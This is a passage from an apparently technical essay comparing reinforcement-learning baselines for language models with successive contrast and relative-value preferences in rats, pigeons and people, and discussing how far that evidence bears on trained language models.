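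Suppose four answers receive rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the reward for a good answer falls to 1, the mean and standard deviation both become 0.5, and the advantages don't change. A model that used to receive 10 therefore gets the same update from this group as a model that has only ever received 1. Without the division, the advantages shrink from ±5 to ±0.5, so the model learns more slowly, but its earlier reward still has no effect on the update.

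A group-relative baseline therefore has no memory, and without memory there can be no successive contrast. Its nearest animal counterpart is simultaneous contrast.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that closely resembles simultaneous contrast. Suppose a grader gives wrong answers −2 or −1, depending on how bad they are, and right answers 1 or 2. In a group that scores −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75, so the last answer has an advantage of +0.75 and training reinforces it even though it is wrong. In a group with three answers that score 2, the same answer would have an advantage of −2.25.

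Their remedy is to keep the baseline at or above the score of a minimally correct answer. They tested it on models that learned to judge solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Models trained this way on either subject did better on the other than models trained with the ordinary group mean.

The cancellation proof limits what this remedy can do on average. Suppose every answer to a prompt is wrong, and the model gives an answer with reward −1 a quarter of the time and one with reward −2 the rest. The −1 answer still has a positive advantage, so in a simple softmax policy its probability rises on average with any fixed baseline, including one set at the threshold for correctness. If the remedy helps on such prompts, it must be through the size and sign of individual updates. On prompts with some right answers, it can also change the average update, because the baseline then depends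 partly on the answer being scored.

The ordinary group mean also has this dependence, since it includes each answer's own score, but here the effect is harmless. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that, before dividing by the standard deviation, using the group mean only shrinks the leave-one-out advantage by a constant factor. With four answers the factor is three quarters, so a leave-one-out advantage of +0.33 becomes +0.25.

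Baselines built from past results are closer to successive contrast. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running estimate of how often a model solves each prompt, and compares each new answer's reward with the estimate from before that answer. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) calls this kind of estimate a "temporal baseline" and a group mean a "spatial baseline".

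Xu and Ding discount old results faster in their baseline estimate when the model's policy has changed a lot. This makes sense when the model's ability changes. But if the grader suddenly became stricter while the policy stayed the same, old results would be discounted slowly, and answers would score below the baseline for some time.

Even then, another step in their method could hide the effect. This step subtracts the average advantage of the whole batch of prompts and divides by the spread. In the runway example, the shifted learner's errors are −8 for a run and −9 for a pause. Over a large batch of trials they average −8.1, and subtracting that leaves +0.1 and −0.9, the same as the control's errors. A lag would still show after this step only if the reward had fallen for some prompts and not for others.

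A learned critic that lags behind the reward resembles successive contrast most closely, because its prediction comes from earlier experience of similar situations. The resemblance is in the error and in the typical short run of updates, but the average update is the same as for a control when the method compares the full reward with the critic's prediction.

Venkatraman and colleagues combine both comparisons by mixing a critic's prediction with the average score of the other answers, giving the critic more weight when its predictions are accurate. They also show that a critic can use information hidden from the model, such as the correct solution or the other answers and their scores. This does not bias the average update as long as the information does not depend on the token the critic is judging. Because the comparison that determines credit can use facts the model cannot see, it is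 unlikely to describe anything the model itself is doing.

### An error for each action

A baseline that depends on the action breaks the condition in the proof. Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, propose such a baseline deliberately. Alex Turner wanted to imitate the reward prediction error of animals. A learner that takes an unusual action already has the information that it took it, he reasoned, so the right comparison is with the reward expected from that action rather than from the situation as a whole. He called the result action-conditioned error. In a task with immediate rewards, the two changes after each action are

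H(a) ← H(a) + α (r − Q(a))

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η (r − Q(a))

where H(a) is the preference for the action, Q(a) is the estimate of its reward, and α and η are step sizes.

In Turner's example, a language model continues the words "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Each word starts at 50% probability, all estimates start at zero and all step sizes are 1. With an ordinary critic, whose prediction jumps to the latest reward, the probability of "wedding" goes from 50% to 73%, 82%, 82% and 88% over one sequence of four choices, and approaches 100% with more trials. With action-conditioned error, the first "wedding" has an error of 1, which raises its probability to 73%, and the first "party" has an error of 0.5, which lowers the probability of "wedding" to 62%. Both estimates are then correct, so every later error is zero and the probabilities stay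 at about 62% for "wedding" and 38% for "party".

The end point changes because the expected change in a preference is now proportional to π(a)(q(a) − Q(a)), which is zero once the estimates are accurate, however different the rewards are. Under the ordinary update, it is proportional to π(a)(q(a) − v), so the better action keeps gaining as long as the learner sometimes takes the worse one.

With equal step sizes, the preference and the estimate for an action always change by the same amount. Each preference therefore ends at its starting value plus the action's reward, and each action's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e to the power of its reward. Maximising reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy gives an optimum of the same form. One reader of the proposal preferred such penalties because their effects are easier to analyse.

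The main objection is that this learner does not fully maximise reward. Another reader gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for an action that could injure a co-worker. With equal starting preferences, the robot would keep choosing the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices, and further experience would not make it safer. Turner replied that a system can learn to reason correctly without unlimited reinforcement of one line of reasoning.

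Readers also disputed Turner's claim that the fluctuating critic caused the collapse onto one action. They blamed poor exploration and a step size that never shrinks. The runway example partly supports them. Even with a perfectly accurate and stable baseline, the gap between running and pausing grows by 0.18 step sizes, and it keeps growing until the learner never pauses. When one action is better, maximising expected reward requires this collapse.

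Michael Einhorn tried the method on a very small language model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. With PPO, a policy-gradient method with a critic, the model quickly settled on the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. With action-conditioned error, it alternated at first but later drifted towards a mixed strategy. The results varied between trials, and Turner and Einhorn thought the policy might eventually become uniform, losing everything it had learned about reward.

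Turner modelled action-conditioned error on animal learning, but it does not produce successive contrast in the simple case. Suppose a learner starts with no preference and trains with a reward of 10 for running and nothing for pausing. The gap between its preferences ends at 10. When the reward falls to 1, the estimate for running falls from 10 towards 1, and the gap falls with it. A control that has always earned 1 has a gap of 1, so the shifted learner approaches the control from above and never runs less than the control. The Rescorla-Wagner formula gives the same gradual decline.

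### The learners compared with rats

The next table compares the learners with the main features of contrast in rats. In the softmax row, the method compares the full reward with a lagging baseline, which could be a running average or a critic.

| Learner | Undershoot after a cut | Recovery | Effect of a larger cut | Cuts against rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Yes | Yes, in three to five days for drinking | Larger undershoot, best predicted by the ratio of the rewards | Cuts produce contrast more readily |
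| Reinforcement comparison | Yes, on average | Yes, as the reference reward falls | Larger undershoot, set by absolute amounts | Equal in preferences, but a ceiling hides part of the effect of rises |
| Softmax gradient, lagging baseline | In many short runs, but not in the average preference | Yes, as the baseline falls or after a pause | Larger drop in short runs, set by absolute amounts | Equal in preferences, with the same ceiling |
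| Group-relative baseline | No | Nothing to recover from | None | No successive contrast in either direction |
| Action-conditioned error | No, it approaches the control from above | Nothing to recover from | Longer decline | No contrast in either direction |

Reinforcement comparison comes closest, but its response doesn't depend only on the ratio of the two amounts. With the same policy as before, a cut from 32 to 4 changes the gap between its preferences by −19.4 step sizes, and a cut from 16 to 2 changes it by half as much, although both cuts are eightfold. The rule would need the logarithm of the amount as its reward to treat the two cuts alike, as rats should.

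The claim that a baseline has no average effect holds exactly only for the expected gradient. A learner training on finite samples takes steps of some size, and when its probability of running is already high, a drop in preference changes that probability more than an equal rise does. After one trial with a step size of 0.1, the shifted softmax learners run 89.4% of the time on average and the controls 90.2%. With a step size of 1, the figures are 68% and 91%. Clipping can add to the difference. Many methods take several small steps on the same results and stop pushing once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, which *OR Else* (2026) treats as a separate choice from the baseline. With a limit of 20%, a disappointing run can lower running from 90% to 72%, but a disappointing pause can only lower pausing from 10% to 8%, which raises running to 92%. Clipping therefore removes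 the rare large update that would have balanced the common small ones, and the average learner may then undershoot. An imperfect critic matters when a method uses its predictions for later situations in place of the reward, which Venkatraman and colleagues advise against for language models because it biases training. Suppose the critic still predicts 10 for a rat halfway down the runway after the reward has fallen to 1. Setting off then looks as good as it did before the cut, so the shifted learner's tendency to run grows faster than the control's until the critic's predictions adjust, which is the opposite of contrast.

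## Do animals keep preferences formed by comparison?

Contrast usually fades within days, so it is weak evidence about dispositions. A preference that an animal carries into a new choice is better evidence, because it shows a lasting effect of training. Suppose an animal learns about two equally rewarded options, one presented beside a better alternative and the other beside a worse one. The experimenter then offers the two equal options together, without rewarding either. Nothing in the new choice favours either option, so a consistent preference must come from training. An animal that had stored only how much reward each option gave should have no preference. If training had credited each option by comparison with its alternative, the animal should prefer the one that used to be the better of its pair.

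### Belke's pigeons

The psychologist T. W. Belke ran this test in 1992 with pigeons that pecked for food on variable-interval schedules. On these schedules, food becomes available after an unpredictable wait, which averages 20 seconds on a 20-second schedule. The food then stays available until the bird's next peck collects it, so a bird gets more food by occasionally visiting a poor option than by pecking only at a rich one.

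The birds learned about two pairs of colours. In one pair, white gave a reward every 20 seconds on average and red every 40. In the other, green gave one every 40 seconds and yellow every 80. Red and green therefore gave rewards at the same rate, but red was the worse option in its pair and green was the better one.

Belke then offered red and green together in short sessions without food. Gallistel (2025) reports in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* that the birds spent four times as long on green as on red and pecked green four times as often. In *The active time model of concurrent choice*, Cleaveland (2024) compares this result with three later experiments of the same design, by John Gibbon, by Williams and Bell, and by McKenzie and Cleaveland. All three found a preference for the option trained beside the poorer alternative.

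A pigeon that remembered absolute amounts of food might prefer red to green, rather than be indifferent between them. Pigeons divide their time between two schedules roughly in proportion to the food each provides, which is known as the matching law. They therefore spend about a third of their time on red when white is the alternative, and about two thirds on green when yellow is. Since red and green yield similar amounts of food, red yields about twice as much for each second spent on it. A pigeon that remembered this rate would prefer red, so the strong preference for green is harder to explain without some kind of comparison.

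### A policy learner in the same experiment

A policy learner with the softmax rule would also come to prefer green. Let the value of each colour be the number of times it pays in 40 seconds, so that white is worth 2, red 1, green 1 and yellow 0.5. At the start, the learner chooses each colour of a pair half the time. The expected change in a colour's preference is the step size times its probability times its advantage:

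- Red: 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 step sizes
- Green: 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = +0.125 step sizes

The learner's preference for red falls because red's reward of 1 is below its pair's average of 1.5, and its preference for green rises because green's reward of 1 is above its pair's average of 0.75. With a step size of 0.1, the learner would choose green over red only 51% of the time after one average trial with each pair, but about 80% of the time after 45. A learner that estimates each colour's value separately would arrive at 1 for both and have no preference. The first learner's preference for green would develop with or without a baseline, because softmax credit is relative on average in both cases.

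This depends on the learner storing one preference for each colour and using it wherever that colour appears. If the learner kept a separate preference for each pair of colours, red and green together would be a new pair, and the learner would start again by choosing each 50% of the time.

The calculation also treats the values as fixed, which would lead the learner to eventually choose white and green every time. On the pigeons' schedules, its preference would stop growing well before that, because food accumulates on a neglected colour. When the learner divides its pecks in proportion to the food available, a peck yields the same amount of food on average on both colours of a pair, so neither colour has an advantage and the average update is zero.

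At that point the learner chooses white over red, and green over yellow, by 2 to 1. Under the softmax rule, those odds correspond to a gap of 0.69 between two preferences. If all preferences started at zero, white and green end at about +0.35 and red and yellow at about −0.35. The gap between green and red is therefore also 0.69, and the learner would prefer green by 2 to 1. So relative credit predicts the direction of Belke's result but not its size. Gibbon similarly noted that the pigeons' habit of spending twice as long on green as on yellow, and half as long on red as on white, could explain only a 2 to 1 preference for green over red.

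### Other pairs of options

Gibbon also gave his pigeons a choice between white and green. White had been rewarded twice as often, yet the birds preferred green by 2 to 1. The policy learner would choose them equally often, because it has the same preference for both colours. In an equivalent test, McKenzie and Cleaveland did find indifference between a 30-second option trained beside a 60-second one and a 60-second option trained beside a 120-second one.

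Brown and Cleaveland removed the difference within each pair, so both options in one pair gave a reward every 30 seconds and both options in the other gave one every 60. When the birds then chose between a 30-second option and a 60-second one, they had no preference on average. Relative credit predicts this, because no option had done better than its partner.

*Value transfer in concurrent-schedule discriminations by pigeons* (Zentall, Weaver and Sherburne, 1996) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. Zentall, Weaver and Sherburne objected that Belke's pigeons might simply have continued their earlier habits, because he had tested a colour they had learned to peck more than its partner against one they had learned to peck less. To reduce this problem, they trained eight pigeons to choose between a 20-second and an 80-second colour, and between a 40-second colour and a different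 80-second one. They then tested the two 80-second colours, each the worse option in its pair, against each other.

If animals credit options by comparison, the 80-second colour trained beside the 20-second one should be the less attractive of the two, because it was compared with a better option. The pigeons instead preferred that colour by about 3 to 1 on the first day of testing, averaging 258 pecks to 87.

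Zentall and colleagues proposed that some of the value of a good option transfers to whatever appears beside it. To test this, they stopped giving food for pecking the 20-second colour in one group of four birds and the 40-second colour in the other. The preference disappeared in the birds that no longer got food for the 20-second colour. Only 38% of their pecks went to its old partner, compared with 68% in the other group. The birds therefore seem to have associated the poor colour with the rich one.

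Aitken (1999), in *Alternative accounts are preferable to value transfer theory*, disputed this explanation in a comment on four later experiments with similar results. A simpler possibility is that the birds preferred the colour where pecks had produced food more often, 2.8% of the time compared with 2.0% for the other 80-second colour. They had spent little time on the preferred colour during training, so food was often available when they returned to it. Zentall and colleagues rejected this possibility because the birds with the largest difference in food rate did not have the strongest preference. With only eight birds, however, they could easily have missed such a relationship.

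### Choosing or leaving

Gallistel argues that a pigeon leaves each option at a random moment, and that training sets only how long it stays on average. On this account, which builds on a model of Gibbon's, Belke's pigeons were not choosing between red and green. One reason to believe this is that pigeons are no more likely to leave late in a visit than early in one. If they were weighing the growing chance that food was waiting elsewhere, they should become more likely to leave as time passed.

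In Gallistel's formula, the average stay at an option is proportional to the average wait for food at the alternative. Suppose the stay is a tenth of that wait. The bird then stays on red for 2 seconds at a time, because the average wait on white is 20 seconds, and on green for 8 seconds, because the average wait on yellow is 80. It stays on white for 4 seconds. If it keeps to these times in the tests, it spends four times as long on green as on red and twice as long on green as on white, as Belke and Gibbon found.

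The account fits the other tests less well. The table compares the results with predictions from the policy learner once its preferences have settled, from Gallistel's formula, and from the assumption that an animal remembers only how often each option was scheduled to deliver food and divides its time accordingly. The numbers are average waits for food in seconds.

| Options in the test | Pigeons' preference | Policy learner | Leaving times | Scheduled food only |
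|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (beside 20) or 40 (beside 80) | 4:1 for the one beside 80 (Belke) | 2:1 for the one beside 80 | 4:1 for the one beside 80 | None |
| 20 (beside 40) or 40 (beside 80) | 2:1 for 40 (Gibbon) | None | 2:1 for 40 | 2:1 for 20 |
| 30 (beside 60) or 60 (beside 120) | None (McKenzie and Cleaveland) | None | 2:1 for 60 | 2:1 for 30 |
| 30 (beside 30) or 60 (beside 60) | None on average (Brown and Cleaveland) | None | 2:1 for 60 | 2:1 for 30 |
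| 80 (beside 20) or 80 (beside 40) | 3:1 for the one beside 20 (Zentall and colleagues) | 1.4:1 for the one beside 40 | 2:1 for the one beside 40 | None |
| 20 (beside 80) or 40 (beside 80) | 3:1 for 20 (Zentall and colleagues) | 1.4:1 for 20 | None | 2:1 for 20 |

No account fits all six tests. Leaving times explain Belke's and Gibbon's results exactly but fail on the other four. Relative credit gets the direction right in four of the six, but it underestimates Belke's effect. Gibbon's result also conflicts with McKenzie and Cleaveland's, because both experiments used the same ratios between the schedules.

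Cleaveland favours the active time model, another account based on switching, in which the time since a pigeon's last peck determines how likely it is to switch with the next one. When pigeons chose between a 20-second and a 60-second schedule, their chance of leaving the richer one fell from 43% after the shortest gaps between pecks to 8% after gaps of two to three seconds. Their chance of leaving the poorer one was above 70% after gaps of any length. The difference between a "rich" habit and a "lean" habit is therefore larger when a bird pecks more slowly.

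Misak and Cleaveland tested this in 2011 by repeating Belke's comparison and controlling how long the pigeons waited before responding. The pigeons chose the option trained beside the poorer alternative 55% of the time after short waits and 71% after long waits. This is the best evidence that learned switching contributes to the preference, because a fixed preference for one colour would not be expected to vary with the wait.

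Learned switching is an alternative to the idea that the pigeons valued green more than red, but it is more compatible with relative credit. Training could have credited staying when the bird was on green, because yellow was worse, and leaving when it was on red, because white was better. The bird would then have learned by comparison when to stay or leave, without learning what green was worth. Cleaveland doubts that any single mechanism explains all such choices and expects the answer to depend on the procedure.

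### People choosing between symbols

Experiments with people avoid some of these problems, because a person makes one choice at a time and does not have to travel between options. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, Tilmann Klein, Markus Ullsperger and Gerhard Jocham had 75 people in three experiments choose between abstract symbols. After each choice, they saw whether the chosen symbol had paid out and whether the other would have. They learned about two pairs in random order and then, without warning, had to choose between symbols from different pairs.

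In one test, the symbols in one pair had given a reward 70% and 50% of the time, and those in the other pair 50% and 30%. Participants then chose between the better symbols of the two pairs, and between the worse ones. Their first choices were no better than chance, although one symbol in each new pair had given a reward 20 percentage points more often than the other. The difference within each original pair was also 20 points, so a learner that stored only those differences would have been indifferent too.

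Confusion at the sudden change could also explain this result, so the researchers included a test in which confusion should not produce a preference. Two symbols had each paid out 70% of the time, one beside a symbol that paid 20% and the other beside one that paid 50%. Participants also completed a second version with slightly higher payout rates. In their first choice between the equal symbols, they tended to pick the one that had appeared beside the lower-paying symbol. This happened both in the 30 people tested outside the scanner and in the 24 tested inside it.

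In the last experiment, 21 people learned about two pairs of symbols. The symbols in one pair paid out 60% and 10% of the time, and those in the other paid out 80% and 70% of the time. When offered the 60% and 80% symbols together, people tended to choose the 60% one, which was the worse option.

For the first two experiments, the researchers fitted two models to each person's learning and used them to predict the first choices in the new pairs. A model that learned the difference between the symbols in a pair assigned the choices people made an average probability of 62% to 63%. The model that learned each symbol's payout rate assigned them 42% to 43%, which is worse than guessing.

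The brain scans also fit learning by comparison. People whose striatal activity depended more strongly on the expected difference between the two payouts also made first choices closer to the relative model's predictions. The researchers looked for a region with a signal suited to learning both symbols' absolute values but did not find one. Brain scans could miss a brief signal of this kind, so people may still have stored absolute values.

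The bias faded within ten trials with the new pair, during which people still saw the rewards from both symbols. In the second half of the 30 trials, the scanned group still slightly preferred the symbol that had earlier been paired with the less rewarding one. The other group had a similar tendency, but it was not statistically reliable.

### Does a policy gradient fit the human results?

Klein and colleagues concluded that their results were incompatible with policy learning. They argued that a policy learner would need a new policy for each new pair. This would explain chance performance in the first test but not the preference between two symbols with the same payout rate.

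The argument is sound for a learner that stores a separate policy for each pair, but not for one that stores a single preference for each symbol. If the second kind of learner starts from equal probabilities, the first expected change in its preference for the 70% symbol is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.45), or +0.125 times the step size, when the symbol is paired with the 20% one, but only +0.05 when it is paired with the 50% one. The learner therefore prefers the 70% symbol that had the poorer partner. In the last experiment, the changes are +0.125 for the 60% symbol and +0.025 for the 80% symbol, so the learner wrongly prefers the 60% symbol, as the participants did. In the test that people failed, both of the better symbols gain 0.05 and both of the worse ones lose 0.05, which makes the learner indifferent. Further training would not change any of these orderings as long as the learner had the same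 number of trials with each pair.

Klein and colleagues also tried an actor-critic model, which predicted the first choices poorly. A simple actor-critic changes only the preference for the option just chosen, so its preferences depend partly on how often the learner chose each option. The researchers suspected a similar bias in a closely related model, which learned more from chosen than from unchosen options. How often people had chosen each symbol did not predict which one they preferred in the tests with equal payout rates. The poor fit is evidence against the simple actor-critic, but the full softmax update changes both preferences in opposite directions and does not have the same problem.

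The striatal signal is a more serious difficulty for a pure policy learner. It shrank when people expected a larger difference, which makes sense if they were estimating the difference and stopped adjusting once their estimate was right. A policy learner's preference for the better symbol would keep growing for as long as that symbol did better. Li and Daw's earlier scans, in which expectation had no effect, fit policy learning more closely. Comparing short and very long training might distinguish the two accounts, since the bias should level off if people estimate differences but keep growing if they learn a policy. Under both accounts, the comparison with the old partner affects the later choice.

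### Rescaled values

People might also store a value for every option but rescale it relative to the other values in the same setting. Rescaling makes nearby values easier to tell apart, but values from different settings can then no longer be compared. In *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues compare two common forms of rescaling. For pairs of options, their version of range adaptation divides each value by the larger value in the pair, while divisive normalisation divides it by the sum of the two.

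Both forms reproduce the direction of Belke's result. With the values used above, range adaptation gives red 0.5 and green 1, and divisive normalisation gives red one third and green two thirds.

The human experiments count against this simple form of range adaptation. It gives the better symbol of every pair a value of 1, so it predicts that people would be indifferent between the two 70% symbols, and between the 60% and 80% symbols. People in fact preferred the 70% symbol that had the poorer partner, and preferred the 60% symbol to the 80% symbol. Divisive normalisation predicts both preferences. It gives the 70% symbol with the poorer partner a value of 0.78 and the other 0.58, and it gives the 60% symbol 0.86 and the 80% symbol 0.53.

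Divisive normalisation is much harder to distinguish from relative credit. It predicts the same direction of preference as the settled policy learner in all six pigeon tests. The human test with different payout rates could in principle separate them, because divisive normalisation gives the 70% symbol a value of 0.58 and the 50% symbol 0.63, while a learner that stores differences gives them equal values. But this gap is small, and people who chose at chance could have been following either rule.

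### Hunger during learning

Animals may also value an option more if they were in greater need when they learned about it. Klein and colleagues cite experiments with starlings, fish and an invertebrate in which an animal's state during learning affected its later choices. In the fish experiment, banded tetras preferred stimuli they associated with greater past deprivation. A pigeon that learned about green while food was scarce might value it for the same reason, without having compared it with yellow.

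State of need does influence preferences, but these tests are evidence for something else. It does not fit Belke's design well, because experiments of this type alternate the two pairs within a session, so a bird's hunger would be similar when it met red and when it met green. It fits the human experiments even less well, because participants earned 3 cents for each payout and the two pairs came in random order.

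### When people learn absolute values

People's tendency to learn by comparison depends on what they expect to do with the values. Juechems and colleagues asked people to advise manufacturers of replica cars and antiques. The participants learned the market prices of six items, arranged in three pairs, by clicking on them to see sample sale prices. One group then chose only within these pairs, while the other also chose between items from different pairs. Neither group got feedback on these choices.

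Both groups then learned about six new items in the same way and took a surprise test with every possible pair. Differences in the test should therefore come from what the participants expected to need. The group with experience of mixed pairs chose the more valuable item more often.

One item with an average price of 280 had been the better of its pair, while items priced at 300 and 320 had each been the worse of theirs. The group that had only chosen within pairs preferred the 280 item to both higher-priced items. The group that had chosen across pairs leaned slightly towards the higher-priced items. The difference between the groups was statistically clear in one of the two comparisons and borderline in the other. The analysis included only 46 people, but an online experiment with more than 200 people, who learned probabilities of winning instead of prices, had the same overall result.

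When asked to estimate each item's price, people in both groups remembered something about the amounts as well as which item of a pair was better, so even the group that chose only within pairs did not store purely relative values. In that group, some people's estimates fitted an absolute scale better and others' fitted a relative one better. Juechems and colleagues suggest that a single adjustable weight, from fully absolute to fully relative, could produce this range, but they did not test how people learn the weight.

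A policy learner with a fixed update rule would not adapt in this way. Participants chose between items from different pairs without feedback and before they had seen the second set of items, so no reward could have corrected the new preferences. People presumably realised that they might need to compare items from different pairs and paid more attention to the prices.

The amount of information matters too. Klein and colleagues note that their results may not apply when people see only the outcome of the option they chose. They cite earlier work by Palminteri and colleagues, who found some relative learning in that situation, but less. Comparison plausibly has more influence when both outcomes are on the screen. Pigeons see only the food they earn, so they would have to compare it with the other outcome from memory.

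### What kind of disposition

These experiments suggest that reward learning can leave a tendency to favour an option because it was better than its former alternatives. The human evidence is stronger than the pigeon evidence because it includes a preference for an option that gave less reward and is harder to explain by switching habits. The tendency is tied to particular options and to the setting in which the learner met them. It can also be short-lived. People lost most of it within ten trials of new feedback, and the preference Zentall and colleagues found in pigeons had disappeared by the sixth session of unrewarded tests.

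A learner can have this tendency without any goal of outdoing the alternatives. The policy learner in Belke's experiment starts the test with one number for green and one for red, and no record of yellow or white. It favours green only because green's number is higher. People's choice of the 60% symbol over the 80% one is also poor evidence of a desire to come out ahead, because the 80% symbol was the better of the two on the screen.

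To detect a goal of that kind, an experimenter would have to make the animal give up food to pursue it. For example, an animal that knew all the amounts could choose between five pellets where the alternative gives one and six pellets where the alternative gives ten. An animal that wanted food would take the six, and one that cared about beating the alternative would take the five. Belke's test and its successors do not offer such a choice, because the old alternatives are absent when the animal chooses.

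## How far the animal evidence reaches language models

Several differences could stop the animal results from carrying over to language models. One is that a model in training usually doesn't observe its reward, because the score need not appear in its input text. In contrast, a pigeon that comes to prefer green has eaten the food it earned on green, and a person in the symbol experiments has seen each payout on a screen.

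### Where the expectation is

After ten days of 32% sucrose, a rat still expects strong sucrose on the eleventh day, and this expectation affects how much it drinks. In policy-gradient training, the expectation is usually a number outside the policy. A critic may predict a reward of 0.8 for a mathematics problem, but the model does not receive that prediction while it writes its answer. The prediction affects the model only through the update afterwards, and developers normally discard the critic when training ends. If the expectation is a group average instead, the software uses it for only one group of answers.

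A finished model could show successive contrast only if its weights encoded something like an expectation of reward and its input showed that the present reward was smaller. Ordinary training can produce both conditions but guarantees neither. Some systems use a single network for the policy and the critic, with a separate output for each. Training the critic then changes weights that also produce the answers, so the shared layers come to encode information about expected reward. That information remains after the critic's output is removed, although the update does not ensure that the policy uses it. As for the input, a model working through a long programming task may see test results or a score along the way.

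A language model also begins reinforcement learning with behaviour it has learned from text. Human writing often describes people comparing what they got with what they expected, or with what someone else got. A model that favours the better of two options may have learned to do so from this writing.

It is also uncertain how far a preference would carry over to new choices. The policy learner that reproduced the direction of Belke's result kept a separate number for each colour, whereas a language model uses the same weights to produce all its answers. An update after one prompt can therefore change its answers to other prompts, and the formula for a simple learner does not predict by how much.

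For language models, these differences weaken the evidence on temporary contrast more than the evidence on lasting preferences. An animal drinks less of a smaller reward only if it expects a larger one at the time. It can prefer the option that used to be the better of its pair without any such expectation, as long as earlier comparisons changed whatever produces the choice. A model's weights can keep that kind of change after the baseline is gone.

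### Are human values evidence about trained policies?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner used people as evidence for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He argued that people learn from reward but come to care about things like their dogs, so most would not choose to stimulate their own reward circuitry instead. He thought that many people also care weakly about reward itself, and that humans are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant respects.

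Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, disputed that last step in a comment on the essay. He replied that human brains seem to do a lot besides learning to get reward, and that those other processes strongly affect what people pursue. For example, he thought people's fear of death and their wish for their children to succeed fit poorly with a theory in which all desires come from reward learning. If he is right, the fact that people do not simply pursue reward is weak evidence about a policy trained on reward.

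Turner answered that he was not claiming that people learn only from reward. He added that complicated behaviour does not imply a complicated learning process, since the language model GPT-3 is far more complex than the procedure that trained it. Steven Byrnes, who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, defended the comparison by noting that programmers call an artificial agent a reinforcement learning agent even when its code includes a world model that learns by predicting its inputs, a critic and many fixed parts. He proposed that the brain is roughly such a system, in which the genome specifies some circuits, such as those that regulate heart rate. He accepted that reward is not the only influence on human goals but thought it had an outsized one.

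This defence has a drawback, because the human evidence comes from a different kind of learner than the one the essay's claim is about. Byrnes's system learns a model of the world and plans with it, and he would have limited the essay's claims to learners of that kind. Christiano objected that much of what the essay implied for AI safety would need re-examining if its argument did not cover the methods developers actually use. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a world model.

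A later exchange put rough numbers on the disagreement. One critic used 80%, as an illustration, for the probability that humans would care about things other than reward even if reinforcement learning usually produces systems that care mainly about reward. This could happen because evolution could choose the kind of reinforcement learning and add further mechanisms. At 80%, the fact that humans care about other things favours the hypothesis that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce such systems by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. That would move someone from even odds to about 56% confidence in that hypothesis. A defender of the human evidence put the probability at about 20%, which allows a factor of up to 5 and would move the same person to about 83%.

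Frustration or a search for the missing food may be enough to slow rats after a cut in reward, whatever rule trained their actions. If so, this contrast effect is weak evidence about any learner without those processes. Lasting preferences are somewhat better evidence, because a policy gradient can produce them without frustration or search.

Another objection to the essay is that a policy gradient can train a network to carry out a second kind of learning. Suppose a network is trained on thousands of games in which the rewarded option changes without warning. A good policy tracks recent failures and switches options after, say, five in a row. The trained weights then contain a procedure for learning from reward, although the update formula has no term for a game or a switch. Such a procedure could compare each reward with an expectation within a single conversation, even though no baseline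 remains from training.

### Comparison within a prompt

Language models do compare rewards in this way. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) adapted an experiment on human choice, using eight imaginary slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines in the first pair paid about $15 and $18, those in the second $21 and $24, and so on up to $33 and $36. After each choice, the experimenters added both machines' payouts to a written history included in the next prompt. After 20 rounds, the model chose one machine from each of the 28 possible pairs, without further feedback.

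The most informative choice was between the $18 machine, the better of its pair, and the higher-paying $21 machine, the worse of its pair. The table shows how often two models chose the $21 machine in 30 runs with each type of prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both payouts from a round on one line | 17% | 50% |
| The same, with the difference spelled out | 3% | 13% |
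| Each payout on its own line | 87% | 50% |
| Model first estimates what each machine would pay | 97% | 80% |

Given the plain history, GPT-4 Turbo made the same mistake as the people who preferred a 60% symbol to an 80% one, but only when the two machines' average payouts were close. When choosing between the $18 machine and a $27 one, it correctly chose the $27 machine 80% of the time. When the differences were stated explicitly, Llama-2-70B chose the $18 machine over the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs.

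Habit cannot explain the models' choices, though it might explain those of Belke's pigeons. The history listed payouts but not the model's earlier choices, and each request was independent. The absolute amounts were still in the prompt, and asking the models for an estimate first was enough to make them use those amounts.

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), by the same three researchers, extended the work to five tasks and four models. In two of the five tasks, models given plain histories favoured options that had done well in their original pair or trio more than an ideal chooser would. They did so in four tasks when the comparisons were spelled out. Spelling out the comparisons raised accuracy in the original choices from 75% to 82% but lowered it in new combinations from 77% to 73%, a trade-off similar to one seen in people.

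These experiments are not evidence about what weight updates instil, because no weights changed. The rewards were words in a prompt, and the models "learned" from them only in the sense that a longer history led to better choices. Another result suggests that the bias does not require reinforcement learning. Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, a model trained only to predict text. When the prompt spelled out the comparisons, the model chose the option with the better relative record 91% of the time, against 62.5% for an ideal chooser. When the prompt gave only the plain history, the figure was 61%, so the bias appeared only with the comparisons spelled out.

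Training on text alone can therefore give a model a tendency to judge by comparison. An experimenter who finds this tendency after reinforcement learning has to check whether the model already had it. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

### A reward experiment on the weights

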